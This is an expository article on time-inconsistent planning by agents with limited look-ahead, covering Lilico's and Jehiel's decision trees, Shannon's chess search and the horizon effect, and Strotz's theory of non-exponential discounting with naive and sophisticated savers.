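# Time inconsistency in planning with limited look-ahead

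## How a planner with a short view abandons its own plan

Time inconsistency occurs when an agent plans one action for a later date but chooses another when that date comes, though nothing has happened that the plan did not provide for. The usual examples concern preferences. A person who gives extra weight to the present plans to start saving next year, then puts it off again when next year comes, because that year is now the present. Economists trace the theory of such cases to Robert Strotz's 1955-56 article.

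A short view of the future can produce the same mismatch in an agent whose tastes stay fixed. An agent that sees only a few steps ahead can plan the best course over those steps, take the first one, look ahead again, and find that it no longer wants to follow the rest of the plan. Jehiel (2003), in *Bounded Rationality and Imperfect Learning*, treated this as a case of Strotz's inconsistency and doubted that it could last, since an experienced agent ought to notice that it never does what it planned. He preferred to model an agent that correctly predicts its own later moves and chooses only the present one. Under the two models, the agent can choose opposite actions in the same situation, even in very small examples.

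### Lilico's problem

Lilico's doctoral thesis, *Limited Foresight* (University College London, 2003), gives one of the smallest examples of a planner abandoning its own plan. A single agent makes at most three moves and wants the largest possible total payoff. It first chooses between Down, which yields 1 and ends the problem, and Up, which yields 0 and leads to a second choice. At the second choice, Down yields 0 and ends the problem, while Up yields 2 but leads to a forced third move with a payoff of −3.

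A decision tree represents such a problem with a point for each choice the agent must make, a branch for each action available there, and a payoff on each branch. The standard way to solve a tree is backward induction, which starts at the last choices, finds the best action at each, records its value there, and then moves back to the choice before. In Lilico's tree, going Up at the second choice brings 2 − 3 = −1 and going Down brings 0, so the second choice is worth 0 to an agent that chooses well. Opening with Up is therefore worth 0 + 0 = 0, while opening with Down is worth 1. An agent with full foresight opens with Down, gets 1 and stops.

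Now suppose the agent can see only the payoffs for the current period and the k periods after it, where k is its look-ahead length. In Lilico's example k = 1, so the agent sees this period and the next. (Lilico's formal definitions include the current round, so k = 1 is a horizon of 2 in his notation.) From the opening position, the agent sees that Down pays 1, and that Up pays 0 and leads to a choice between 2 and 0. It can't see the forced loss of 3, which comes one period beyond its horizon. Over the two periods it can see, the best plan is Up followed by Up, which pays a total of 2, compared with 1 for Down, so the agent goes Up.

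One period later, the agent can see the loss of 3. Going Up as planned would yield 2 − 3 = −1, so it goes Down and gets 0. It has given up a certain payoff of 1 to pursue a payoff of 2 that it then declines. It abandons its plan even though the tree and its preferences are unchanged and no chance event has occurred.

An agent that behaves like this is a look-ahead planner. It chooses a best plan for all its own moves within sight, makes the first move, and plans again before the next. It has a moving horizon, which stays the same distance ahead as time passes, whereas a fixed end date gets closer. Someone planning until the end of a one-year lease has twelve months in view in January and one in December, but someone who always looks twelve months ahead has a new month to consider every month. If the agent in Lilico's tree instead had a fixed horizon at the end of period two, it would still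 see only 2 against 0 at its second choice. It would keep to its plan, go Up, and then suffer the loss of 3, which it had not foreseen.

### What lies at the frontier, and who makes the next move

An agent's frontier is the set of positions at the limit of its sight. The agent cannot see the payoffs beyond these positions, so it must assign each position a number in their place, called the frontier value. In Lilico's formal model, the agent ignores everything beyond its horizon, so every frontier value is zero.

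Lilico's example depends on his agent not seeing payoffs beyond its horizon. Jehiel uses another rule, on which an agent with no prediction about a distant choice gives equal weight to every action available there. The average over a single forced move is just that move's payoff, so under this rule Lilico's agent would mark down Up, Up by the full 3 at the outset and never be tempted. The rule also assumes a different kind of limited foresight. An agent must know something about distant payoffs to average them, and Jehiel assumes that his players know the tree but not how they or others will act far down it.

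The look-ahead planner treats its own next move as a plan, a decision about what it will do. A self-forecaster instead treats it as a forecast, a belief like one it might hold about somebody else. It correctly predicts its own later moves within its horizon and chooses only its present move. In Lilico's account, this agent has perhaps met the problem many times and has learned that after opening with Up it goes Down at the next choice. It doesn't know why, because the reason lies beyond its horizon, but the belief is right. So it compares 1 for Down with 0 + 0 for Up, goes Down, and earns 1.

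*Learning to Play Limited Forecast Equilibria* (Jehiel 1998) formalises the idea for two players who repeatedly take turns. A player's forecast assigns to each action the player might take now a particular sequence of the moves that will follow, up to the player's length of foresight. The player picks the action whose predicted sequence yields the largest discounted payoff over that length. In equilibrium the forecasts must be correct for every action, including those the player never takes. This requirement matters in Lilico's problem because the self-forecaster always opens with Down and so never reaches the second choice, yet must have a correct belief about what it would do there. Jehiel's explanation of how players could learn correct beliefs about such positions relies on their making occasional mistakes.

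Another kind of planner, the plan-keeper, carries out its first plan even when a later look favours another course. In Lilico's problem it goes Up, Up, takes the loss of 3, and ends with −1, the worst result in the tree.

### Jehiel's problem, where the broken plan pays

Jehiel's 2003 example of the same phenomenon suggests that a planner who breaks its own plan does not necessarily harm itself, although the self-forecaster has so far looked like the sensible one of the three. He adapted the example from joint work with Lilico that was published later. *Smoking Today and Stopping Tomorrow* (Jehiel and Lilico, 2010) explains why people who smoke when young, with a short horizon of foresight, may give up as their foresight improves.

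The opening is the same as before. Down pays 1 and ends the problem, while Up pays 0 and leads to a second choice between a payoff of 2 for Up and 0 for Down. This time a real third choice follows either way. After Up, Up the agent picks between −1/2 and −1. After Up, Down it picks between 2 and −1. These are all the courses open to it:

| Course | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
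| Down | 1 | – | – | 1 |
| Up, Up, Up | 0 | 2 | −1/2 | 3/2 |
| Up, Up, Down | 0 | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| Up, Down, Up | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Up, Down, Down | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 |

Backward induction gives Up, Down, Up. The third choice is worth −1/2 if the second was Up and 2 if it was Down. At the second choice, Up therefore yields 2 − 1/2 = 3/2 and Down yields 0 + 2 = 2, so the planner chooses Down. At the first choice, Up yields 2 and Down yields 1, so the planner chooses Up.

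At the start, a look-ahead planner with k = 1 values Up at 2 and Down at 1, just as it did in Lilico's tree, so it plans to go Up, Up. At the second choice, it can also see the third-period payoffs. Continuing as planned is now worth 3/2 and Down is worth 2, so it switches to Down and finishes with 2. Full foresight gives the same result, but this planner reached it for a bad reason. It first went Up to get a different payoff of 2, which it never collected, and did not foresee the one it received.

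The choice of frontier value does not change this planner's behaviour. Under the equal-weight rule, the frontier value after Up, Up is −3/4, the average of −1/2 and −1, so the plan Up, Up is worth 5/4. This is still greater than 1, and the planner switches as before.

The self-forecaster stops at once. It knows that if it went Up now it would go Down next, but it has no prediction about the choice after that. It gives equal weight to the unseen payoffs of 2 and −1, so it values opening with Up at 0 + 0 + 1/2 = 1/2. Down is worth 1, so it goes Down. (Jehiel's text mistakenly attributes Down's value of 1 to Up.) Lilico discusses the same tree without any guess about the third period. Opening with Up is then worth 0, and the self-forecaster still goes Down.

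The plan-keeper goes Up, Up and then takes the smaller of the two losses, for 3/2.

| Agent (k = 1 except for full foresight) | Total in Lilico's problem | Total in Jehiel's problem |
|---|---|---|
| Full foresight | 1 | 2 |
| Look-ahead planner | 0 | 2 |
| Self-forecaster | 1 | 1 |
| Plan-keeper | −1 | 3/2 |

Once the planner has made its first move, it does better in both columns by changing its mind than by keeping to the plan (0 rather than −1, and 2 rather than 3/2). In Lilico's problem, the harm came from the opening move. Whether the inconsistency does any harm therefore depends on the comparison. The planner gets 1 less than the self-forecaster in Lilico's tree and 1 more in Jehiel's.

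No way of reading the visible payoffs does well in both trees, because the payoffs in the first two periods are identical (1 for stopping, 0 for going on, then 2 or 0). An agent with k = 1 that makes no guess about the rest must therefore make the same opening move in each, although Down is right in Lilico's tree and Up is right in Jehiel's. If it met the two equally often, the planner and the self-forecaster would both earn 1 on average, against 3/2 for full foresight and 1/4 for the plan-keeper. An average over two invented trees means little, but it does show that the examples alone can settle very little about which agent reasons better.

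Knowing one's own later behaviour doesn't break the tie either. In both trees, the self-forecaster knows that at the second choice it would pass up a visible 2 for a visible 0. A very reflective agent might infer that something beyond the horizon must favour Down by more than 2. But the forecast alone doesn't show whether the difference comes from a heavy loss behind Up, as in Lilico's tree, or mostly from a prize behind Down, as in Jehiel's. Neither author's self-forecaster attempts this inference anyway.

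In another of Lilico's trees, an inconsistent agent does better than a consistent one. Stopping brings 2, while carrying on brings 1 and leaves the chance to stop for 2 in the next round. An agent with k = 1 plans to carry on once and then stop, for a total of 3 rather than 2. In the next round it makes the same comparison and again prefers to carry on once more before stopping. It keeps putting off the stop until it has collected 1 + 1 + 2 = 4, more than the 3 it had planned on. Lilico calculates that an agent that considered only plans it would keep finishes with 2. He takes this as a reason to doubt that the best courses of action are always among the consistent ones.

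### What a switch needs

These examples share a structure that a little algebra brings out. Take the agent's second choice, and compare the move it had planned there, P, with the alternative, A. From the start the agent could see the immediate payoffs of the two moves, u(P) and u(A). For everything after them it had only the frontier values w(P) and w(A). On its second look it replaces these with what it now finds, v(P) and v(A). It planned P because

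u(P) + w(P) > u(A) + w(A),

and it switches to A if

u(A) + v(A) > u(P) + v(P).

Putting the two together, the agent abandons its plan exactly when

[v(A) − w(A)] − [v(P) − w(P)] > [u(P) + w(P)] − [u(A) + w(A)].

The right side is P's lead over A when the agent made its plan. The left side is the correction from the agent's second look, counted in favour of A. The agent switches to A when the correction is larger than the lead.

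In Lilico's problem the lead is 2 and the correction is 3, all of it from the loss behind P. In Jehiel's problem the lead is also 2, and the correction is 5/2, of which 2 comes from raising the estimate of A and only 1/2 from lowering the estimate of P. Under the equal-weight rule, the lead in Jehiel's problem falls to 3/4 and the correction to 5/4, but the planner still switches. More accurate frontier values lead to smaller corrections. If an agent's frontier values were exactly right, there would be no corrections, and it would keep to its plans however short its look-ahead.

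A planner with a short view abandons its plan only if three conditions hold. First, a payoff must come into view after the planner has begun to act. With a moving horizon, this happens whenever the problem extends beyond what the planner could see at the start. Second, the late payoff must reverse the planner's ranking of its options. If the forced loss in Lilico's tree is reduced from 3 to 1, the planner still discovers it only at the second choice and presumably still regrets it. But going Up is now worth 2 − 1 = 1, which is better than 0, so the planner keeps its plan. Third, the planner must be free to act on the new ranking. A contract signed in the first period would remove that freedom, and so would a first move that left only one way forward. The plan-keeper's own policy also removes it, which is why the plan-keeper can see the loss of 3 coming and still incur it.

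### The technique's origin in chess programs

The method of planning to a limited depth, acting, and planning again comes from computer chess and predates both the economic literature on it and Strotz's article. Claude Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Telephone Laboratories, described it in a paper. Tony Marsland's encyclopedia article *Computer Chess and Search* (1992) traces most early chess programs to that paper.

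Backward induction can in principle solve chess, because the rules force every game to end. *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (Shannon, 1950) showed why this is impractical. A typical position allows about 30 legal moves, so a move by White and a reply by Black give roughly a thousand possibilities, and a game of 40 moves gives about 10^120. A machine that checked one variation every microsecond would need more than 10^90 years to choose its first move.

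Shannon's substitute was to search to a set depth and estimate the value of the positions there with an evaluation function, a formula that scores a position by features visible on the board. His illustrative version counts 9 for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn, takes away half a point for each pawn with certain weaknesses, adds a tenth of a point for each available move, and subtracts the opponent's total, calculated the same way. The score is a frontier value, a number that stands in for play the machine cannot examine. Kaindl remarks in *Minimaxing Theory and Practice* that there are only rare games, such as nim, where anyone knows how to compute the true value of such a position directly.

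The machine works backwards from the frontier as though its estimates there were true. In Shannon's example, White has three moves and Black has three replies to each, so there are nine positions to score. Black will choose the reply that is worst for White, so each White move is worth the lowest of its three scores. Those lowest scores are +1, −7 and −6, and White plays the move worth +1. A deeper search takes the highest value on White's turns and the lowest on Black's. This also settles White's second move in every variation, but the machine plays only the first. At its next turn it searches again from the position on the board, with a frontier further ahead, which makes it a look-ahead planner by construction.

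Shannon also saw that a search can stop at a misleading point. If White captures a queen with its own queen, White is a queen ahead until Black recaptures. A search that stops between the two captures scores the position as a huge gain. This is very close to Lilico's tree, where the 2 is visible and the forced loss is one step further on. Shannon's remedy was to vary the depth. The program should look at least two moves ahead and never more than about ten, searching for as long as any piece is under serious attack and applying its formula only once the position is quiet. A planner that did this would have searched past the 2 in Lilico's problem.

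*Some Necessary Conditions for a Master Chess Program* (Berliner, 1973) named this weakness the "Horizon Effect" and described it as errors that arise from the evaluation function together with the rule for ending the search. Marsland, quoted on the Chessprogramming wiki, described a particularly stubborn form, in which a program facing an unavoidable loss of material inserts delaying moves that push the loss past its maximum depth, where the search doesn't reach it.

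Looking further ahead does not always help. In Lilico's problem, a planner with k = 0 compares only 1 with 0, takes the 1, and does better than a planner with k = 1. It takes k = 2 to do as well as k = 0. Jehiel reports that Nau and Beal found a related effect in computer science in 1980, in models of games where deeper search led to worse decisions. Their cases have a different cause. The backward calculation adds errors by treating uncertain estimates as exact, so extra search can do harm if the estimates at greater depth are hardly more accurate.

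### From a minimising opponent to a theory of the opponent

Jehiel knew the method under the name "bounded look-ahead", for which he cites Judea Pearl's textbook *Heuristics* (1984), and he asked whether economists could use it to describe how people play games. One obstacle is the assumption that the opponent always picks the reply worst for the machine. In a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss, that is simply what a self-interested opponent does. Elsewhere it can be badly wrong. Some payoffs that Jehiel uses for another purpose make the point, if one reads them as a single exchange in which player 1 moves and player 2 replies:

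| Player 1's move | Player 2 replies L | Player 2 replies R |
|---|---|---|
| U | 1 to player 1, 1 to player 2 | 2 to player 1, 2 to player 2 |
| D | 3 to player 1, 5 to player 2 | 1 to player 1, 6 to player 2 |

If player 1 expects player 2 to choose the reply that is worst for player 1, it expects L after U and R after D, so both moves look worth 1. But player 2 maximises its own payoff, so it replies R to either move. After U, R is best for both players, and after D, R gives player 2 a payoff of 6 instead of 5. U is therefore worth 2 to player 1, and D is worth only 1.

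Jehiel found the assumption debatable even in zero-sum games. Each player's evaluation function is its own approximation, and there is no reason why the opponent's should be the same function with the sign reversed. The opponent may also search to a different depth. Still, the method is cautious. If the estimates are close to the truth, a player who follows it secures the value of the game whatever the opponent does, though it may miss the chance to exploit a weak opponent. That suits a designer who wants a program to hold its own against strong players. The method is much less useful for describing a market or a negotiation, where one player's gain need not be another's loss and players often can't observe what others earn, let alone how others value the situations where their look-ahead stops. Economists have borrowed the architecture nonetheless. *Monetary Policy Analysis when Planning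 Horizons are Finite* (Woodford, 2018) uses it to model households and firms, which learn their frontier values from experience.

Jehiel's repair keeps the search and the frontier values but changes how the player treats the opponent. The player predicts what the opponent will do at each position within sight, possibly with probabilities. Taking those predictions as given, it works backwards from the frontier and chooses its own best move at every position where it has the turn. An equilibrium also requires the predictions to be correct.

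The requirement covers the opponent's moves but not the player's own. The player still plans its own later moves by choosing whatever looks best from its present position. Without an opponent, it is the same look-ahead planner as in the one-person problems, which goes Up intending to go Up again, but then goes Down. Jehiel brought in Strotz's work at this point, although Strotz had studied people with unlimited foresight and unusual preferences.

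## Strotz's account of inconsistent plans, applied to a moving horizon

The person in Strotz's theory can see the whole future and still fails to keep a plan. Strotz (1956), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, imagined a consumer with a fixed stock of goods to use up between date 0 and date T. The consumer faces no risk and knows how much satisfaction any amount will bring at any date. At each date τ, the consumer chooses the path of consumption C(t) that maximises

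∫₀ᵀ λ(t − τ) · u[C(t), t] dt.

Here u is the satisfaction from consuming C(t) at date t, and λ is a weight that depends only on how far t lies from the present date τ. Strotz set λ(0) = 1, so the other weights are relative to the weight on the present.

The two factors, u and λ, separate two reasons for caring about a date. Strotz's example is champagne next September 26. He may look forward to it because that day is his birthday, which belongs in u. He may also care about it more as the day approaches, which belongs in λ. As time passes, u stays tied to calendar dates, but the weights in λ move forward with the present.

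Strotz pointed out that the best plan at date 0 is only the one the consumer starts to follow. Later, the consumer has a smaller stock and a shifted set of weights, so a different plan may be best, and it would not be rational to keep to the old one merely because it used to be best. If the consumer reconsiders from time to time, actual consumption follows the first part of one plan, then the first part of the next. A look-ahead planner's moves are also the first parts of successive plans.

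### Why the weights have to be exponential

Strotz derived his main result with the calculus of variations, but he also explained it with three calendar years. Let λ(j) be the weight on a payoff j years away. In 1956, a consumer who is dividing goods between 1957 and 1958 compares them by the ratio λ(2)/λ(1). In 1957 the ratio for the same two years is λ(1)/λ(0), because 1957 is now the present and 1958 is one year off. If the ratios are equal, the consumer makes the same division again and the plan stands. For this to hold for every pair of neighbouring years, the weights must satisfy

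λ(1)/λ(0) = λ(2)/λ(1) = λ(3)/λ(2) = …

If δ is the common ratio, then λ(j) = δʲ, so the weights are exponential. Strotz called this the harmony case.

Suppose instead that the weights are 1 for this year, 0.5 for next year and 0.4 for the year after. In 1956, a payoff of 10 in 1957 is worth 5 to the consumer and a payoff of 15 in 1958 is worth 6, so the consumer plans to wait. In 1957 the same payoffs are worth 10 and 7.5, so the consumer takes the 10. With exponential weights of 1, 0.9 and 0.81, the consumer prefers to wait in both years (12.15 against 9, then 13.5 against 10). Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, cite a reversal of this kind in people, many of whom prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days but, a month later, prefer $100 today to $110 tomorrow.

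Impatience alone does not make plans inconsistent. Someone with δ = 0.1 cares very little about next year but will never reverse a choice between two future years. Uneven weights can cause reversals, but not in every problem. If the payoff in 1958 were 30, the consumer with weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.4 would prefer to wait both when planning and when the time came to choose. A consumer will keep its plans in every problem only if its weights are exponential.

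### Three responses to the conflict

A person whose weights are not exponential may fail to notice the conflict, may bind their later self, or may plan around what that self will do. A small problem in Lattimore and Hutter's paper shows the result of each, although they use it only for the third.

An agent can take 4 in the first period and stop, or take 1 and continue. If it continues, it can take 3 in the second period and stop, or take 1 in the second period and 3 in the third. In the first period, it gives the three periods weights of 2, 1 and 2. In the second period, it gives the second and third periods weights of 3 and 1.

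| Course | Payoffs | Value in period 1 | Value in period 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop at once | 4 | 8 | – |
| Go on, then take 3 | 1, 3 | 5 | 9 |
| Go on, then wait | 1, 1, 3 | 9 | 6 |

An agent that doesn't notice the conflict goes on because it expects to wait. In the second period it takes the 3 instead, which leaves it with 5 by its original weights, the worst value in the table. Strotz called such people spendthrifts, or misers if their weights rise with distance instead of falling.

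If the agent can bind itself in the first period, it gets the 9. Strotz called this precommitment, and took his epigraph from the passage in the *Odyssey* where Odysseus asks to be tied up. His examples include Christmas savings clubs with poor returns and his own choice to have a nine-month salary paid over twelve months, although he could have used the interest. He thought people would precommit far more often if they were certain about their future tastes and opportunities. Since they aren't, they will also pay to keep their options open.

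An agent that can't bind itself may still predict what it will do. It sees that continuing will lead to 5, so it stops at once and gets 8. Strotz called this consistent planning, which means looking for "the best plan among those that he will actually follow". He supposed that most people are born with weights that overvalue whatever is near, and that parents and social pressure teach them to act as if their weights were exponential. On this view, binges and splurges are lapses in which people briefly act on their original weights.

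### From consistent planning to a game between selves

Strotz's account of the problem has lasted better than his solution for the consistent planner. He concluded that such a person should replace the true weights with exponential ones that fall at the rate the true weights are falling now. According to Tyson (2007), in *Management of a Capital Stock by Strotz's Naive Planner*, Robert Pollak's *Consistent Planning* (1968) showed that this analysis was defective. One weakness is that Strotz's equations let the person rearrange consumption within a very short interval but fix the total for that interval, which leaves out a saver's main decision, how much to leave for later.

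Tyson also credits Pollak with the terms "naive" and "sophisticated", which economists still use. A naive agent chooses the best plan by its present weights, expects to follow it, and revises it at each date. A sophisticated agent correctly predicts its later choices and makes the best current choice given them. *Who Saves More, the Naive or the Sophisticated Agent?* (Groneck, Ludwig and Zimper, 2024) compares two such agents with identical preferences, who would respond identically to any given beliefs about later consumption. They differ in what they believe, because the naive agent expects to consume as it now prefers, while the sophisticated agent correctly predicts what it will consume.

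Strotz had already remarked that an individual over time is "an infinity of individuals". He compared them to a family of brothers in which the eldest controls the income from an estate, and every year the eldest dies and the next takes over. Later economists formalized this comparison as a game with one player for each date, who chooses only that date's action and judges the outcome by that date's weights. A consistent plan is then a subgame-perfect equilibrium, which specifies a choice at every position, including those that play never reaches, such that no player would want to depart from it when their turn comes. Tyson credits Bezalel Peleg and Menahem Yaari's 1973 article, along with Pollak's and a 1980 article by Steven Goldman, with correcting Strotz's analysis and starting the debate about equilibrium among one person's successive selves.

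In a problem with a last date and finitely many actions, anyone who knows the weights can solve this game by backward induction. Harder problems may have no solution. Gul and Pesendorfer (2005) build on an example by Peleg and Yaari in *The Revealed Preference Theory of Changing Tastes* to show that Strotz's model may not be well defined when there are infinitely many choices. One reason is that a tiny change in what today's self leaves behind can make tomorrow's self switch from one action to another. Today's self may then have no best amount to leave, because some other amount is always slightly better. Consistent plans also may not exist if each choice can depend on the past only through the present state, such as the remaining stock. Bernheim and Ray (1986) start from this difficulty in *On the Existence of Markov-Consistent Plans Under Production Uncertainty* and show that it disappears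 in problems with a last date when production is uncertain.

The sophisticated agent nevertheless became standard in applied economics. Tyson objects that economists gave too little thought to whether it suits their problems better than the naive agent. He says the theorists who studied sophisticated agents were correcting Strotz's mathematics and did not ask whether real savers are sophisticated. Applied economists then cited them as evidence of standard practice. Tyson grants some truth to David Laibson's 1997 argument for sophistication. People hold much of their wealth in assets that are hard to sell, such as houses and pensions, which suggests they sometimes want to limit their own later choices. But Tyson thinks it may be more realistic to see some retirement plans as incentives that employers and governments designed to influence savers.

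### Short sight as a cut-off in the weights

An agent that ignores everything more than k periods away behaves as if its weights were

λ(j) = 1 for j ≤ k, and λ(j) = 0 for j > k.

This treats payoffs the agent can't see as payoffs it doesn't care about. It gives the right choices for an agent that makes no guess about unseen payoffs, though it may describe short sight poorly. The ratio of neighbouring weights is 1 up to the horizon and 0 at the step across it, so the weights are not exponential. With k = 1, a payoff two periods away has no weight now but gets full weight one period later. Discounting within the horizon doesn't make the weights exponential, because they still drop to 0 beyond it.

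Strotz covered the moving horizon in a footnote. Following a suggestion Paul Rosenstein-Rodan made in 1934, he set the weights to 0 beyond a distance H, so that the horizon at date τ lies at H + τ and moves forward with the consumer. He added that the budget has no such moving horizon. The stock still has to last until T, however little of that time the consumer takes into account.

Lattimore and Hutter cover both moving and fixed horizons. They drop Strotz's assumption that weights depend only on how far away a date is, and prove that an agent's plans are consistent if and only if the weights it uses at each date are proportional to its original weights on all the dates still to come. For the "only if" part, they let the agent choose between a reward at one date and another at a later date. If the ratio of the two weights changes over time, they can set the rewards so that the agent's preference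 changes too. Strotz's result is the special case in which weights depend only on distance.

A fixed end date passes the test because the weight stays at 1 on every date up to the end and at 0 on every date after it. A moving horizon fails because each step raises the weight on one more date from 0 to 1. The agent still keeps its plan unless the newly visible payoffs make another plan better.

The size of the damage depends on the problem. In Lattimore and Hutter's worst case, an agent can collect a reward once, and the reward grows without end while it waits, from 1/2 at the first step to 2/3 at the second, 3/4 at the third and so on. An agent with k = 1 (their H = 2, since they count the present period) sees that the next step's reward is larger and plans to collect it then. It makes the same comparison at every step, so it waits forever and earns nothing. Lilico's agent, described earlier,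 gained by putting off a stop in much the same way, but it earned something while it waited.

Lattimore and Hutter note that game-playing programs with a fixed search depth have this kind of horizon and seem to suffer little from it in practice, presumably because few games reward waiting in this way. They also prove that an agent's loss from changing plans, measured by its initial weights, is at most roughly the sum of the differences between the weights it uses at successive dates. If δ = 0.9, a payoff 50 steps away has a weight of about 0.005, so cutting off the weights there changes little. Without discounting, every step changes one weight by 1, so the bound guarantees little.

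Tyson simulates how a moving horizon affects a saver who doesn't discount the future. The saver lives for 100 periods, can borrow and save at zero interest, and has an income that rises until halfway through life and then falls. With full foresight, the saver borrows early, repays and saves later, and consumes the same amount in every period. Tyson then shortens the horizon to 50, 25 and 10 periods. Consumption is now even only once the saver can see to the end of life, a final stretch as long as the horizon. Before that, consumption tends to follow income, more closely when the horizon is shorter.

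### Eight units over four periods

A smaller saving problem, invented here for illustration, allows an exact comparison between the planner and the self-forecaster. An agent has 8 units to consume over four periods and earns no interest. Consuming c units in a period gives satisfaction ln c, the natural logarithm of c, so each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of satisfaction. For a given amount to consume, total satisfaction is highest when the agent spreads consumption evenly, so an agent with full foresight consumes 2 units in each period.

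In period 1, a look-ahead planner with k = 1 divides the 8 units evenly between the two periods it can see, so it plans 4, 4 and consumes 4. In period 2 it has 4 left and can now see period 3, so it plans 2, 2 and consumes 2. In period 3 it has 2 left and can see to the end, so it plans 1, 1 and follows that plan, which brings its consumption over the four periods to 4, 2, 1, 1. A planner that kept to its first plan would have consumed 4, 4 and had nothing for the last two periods, which is infinitely bad under logarithmic utility.

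The self-forecaster knows in period 1 that it will not consume everything that is left in period 2. Suppose it has a stock W, consumes c now, and correctly predicts that it will consume a share s of the remainder next period. The satisfaction it can see is

ln c + ln[s(W − c)] = ln c + ln(W − c) + ln s.

The share s appears only in the last term, which the present choice can't affect, so the agent sets c = W/2 whatever value of s it predicts. The planner believes that s = 1 and the self-forecaster knows that s = 1/2, but both consume 4 in period 1. For the same reason, both consume 2 in period 2 and 1 in each of periods 3 and 4.

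| Agent | Expects in period 1 | Consumes |
|---|---|---|
| Full foresight | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2, 2, 2, 2 |
| Look-ahead planner | 4, 4 | 4, 2, 1, 1 |
| Self-forecaster | 4, 2 | 4, 2, 1, 1 |

This is an instance of Pollak's result, restated by Groneck and colleagues, that a naive agent with logarithmic utility saves the same fraction of its wealth in each period as a sophisticated one, whatever their weights. The same algebra applies when the agent can see k further periods. It plans to consume a fixed fraction of W − c in each of them, so it maximises ln c + k ln(W − c) plus a constant and consumes W/(k + 1) now.

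Strotz's own formula gives a very different answer. Cut-off weights stay at 1 just after the present, so their rate of change there is 0. His rule would then replace them with weights that never fall, and he noted that a zero rate of change amounts to having no myopia. In a continuous version of the example, a consumer who can see half the remaining time would, under his rule, spread the stock evenly to the end, as if they could see all of it. In a correct calculation, the consumer starts by consuming at twice that rate.

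An observer could not tell from consumption records alone which kind of agent produced 4, 2, 1, 1. *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency* reports a 1981 finding by Donaldson and Selden that, for logarithmic preferences of this kind, a single unchanging utility function can account for the path that naive and sophisticated agents share. In the example, an agent with full foresight and fixed weights of 1, 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 on the four calendar dates would plan 4, 2, 1, 1 at the start and keep to it. To tell these agents apart, the observer would have to ask what they expected or study them in another problem.

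A different utility function is enough to separate the planner from the self-forecaster. Groneck and colleagues use a family of functions with a parameter θ, which measures how strongly the agent dislikes uneven consumption and equals 1 in the logarithmic case. They prove that, when the two agents differ, the sophisticated agent saves more if θ is above 1 and less if θ is below 1, and that the pattern of weights has no influence on the direction. Their proof assumes that every weight is positive, but a direct calculation for the four-period example, with weights of 0 beyond the horizon, comes out the same way:

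| | θ = 1/2 (satisfaction 2√c) | θ = 2 (satisfaction −1/c) |
|---|---|---|
| Look-ahead planner | 4, 2, 1, 1 | 4, 2, 1, 1 |
| Self-forecaster | 4.80, 2.13, 0.53, 0.53 | 3.13, 2.02, 1.43, 1.43 |

The self-forecaster knows that its next self will pass on part of what it receives to a period beyond the current horizon. This makes saving less attractive, because less of each unit saved goes to next period's consumption. It also means that next period's consumption will be low, which makes an extra unit of it more valuable. With logarithmic utility the two effects cancel exactly. If the agent strongly dislikes uneven consumption, the second effect is larger and the agent saves more.

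Correctly predicting one's own later choices does not always help here either. With all four periods weighted equally, the self-forecaster does better than the planner when θ = 2 (about −2.22 against −2.75) but worse when θ = 1/2 (about 10.22 against 10.83).

A sensible rule about what to leave at the horizon would help more than either kind of reasoning about later choices. In an extension of his model, Tyson has the planner aim for a target stock at the horizon, such as two years' basic expenses. Suppose the planner in the example aims to have 4 units left after period 2 and 2 after period 3. These targets work as accurate frontier values, so the planner plans 2, 2 every time and consumes 2, 2, 2, 2, although it still sees only one period ahead.

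### The same problem, with forecasts from different sources

The look-ahead planner is Pollak's naive agent with cut-off weights. The self-forecaster, if it makes no guess beyond its horizon, is likewise Strotz's consistent planner with those weights. The second match follows from the definitions. At date h, the consistent planner chooses its present action to maximise

λ(0)u(h) + λ(1)u(h+1) + λ(2)u(h+2) + …,

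where u(t) is now the payoff at date t and the later payoffs are those that its actual later choices will bring. Setting the weights to 1 up to distance k and 0 beyond it leaves

u(h) + u(h+1) + … + u(h+k).

The self-forecaster maximises the same sum, and since its forecasts are correct, it assumes the same later choices. Suppose the problem has a last date and both agents settle ties in the same way. They choose alike at the last date because no later choices remain. One date earlier, they face the same later choice, so they choose alike again, and the same reasoning applies at each earlier date. They also choose alike in positions that neither ever reaches, because both definitions require correct predictions there too. If the self-forecaster guesses the payoffs it can't see, the guess adds a term to its sum. Giving that term a weight of exactly 0 would remove it.

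Strotz's consistent planner can work out its later choices before it acts, because it sees every payoff up to the last date, including those it gives no weight, and knows what its weights will be at every later date. In the saving example, it can reason that in period 2 it will care about period 3 and so will keep half of its remaining stock. The short-sighted agent can't reason this way in period 1, because it can't see period 3. If it correctly expects to keep half, it must have learned this from experience with similar problems.

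Lattimore and Hutter show that the endless version of the growing-reward problem has exactly two consistent plans for an agent with k = 1. The agent collects the reward either at any odd-numbered step it reaches or at any even-numbered one. In both plans, its prediction of its next choice is self-fulfilling. If it expects to collect at the next step, it waits for the larger reward, and if it doesn't, it sees nothing to gain by waiting and collects now. The even-numbered plan yields 2/3 and the odd-numbered plan 1/2, so Lattimore and Hutter suggest that the first self, which moves first, should choose the even one.

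Suppose now that the rewards stop after ten steps. The agent will collect at step 10, so it waits at step 9. At step 8 it knows that it would wait at step 9, and step 10 is beyond its horizon, so it collects. Working back to the start leaves only the even-numbered plan, and the agent gets 2/3 at step 2. If the rewards stopped after nine steps, only the odd-numbered plan would survive, and the agent would take 1/2 at once. The correct forecast at step 1 therefore depends on whether the distant last step is odd or even. Strotz's agent can see the end and count back from it, but a self-forecaster that sees one step ahead would need experience of problems of the right length. Experience with ten steps would mislead it in a problem with nine. The look-ahead planner, which got nothing in the endless version, waits until step 10 and collects 10/11, the largest reward available.

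## New tastes, new information and a longer view told apart

A look-ahead planner makes the same choices as a naive agent whose weights drop to 0 at the horizon, but they may abandon their plans for different reasons. In Strotz's theory, people drop yesterday's plan because the date is later and their weights have moved with it, not because their tastes have changed unexpectedly or they know more about the future. Read strictly, this excludes the look-ahead planner, which at its second choice has information about a payoff that it missed at its first.

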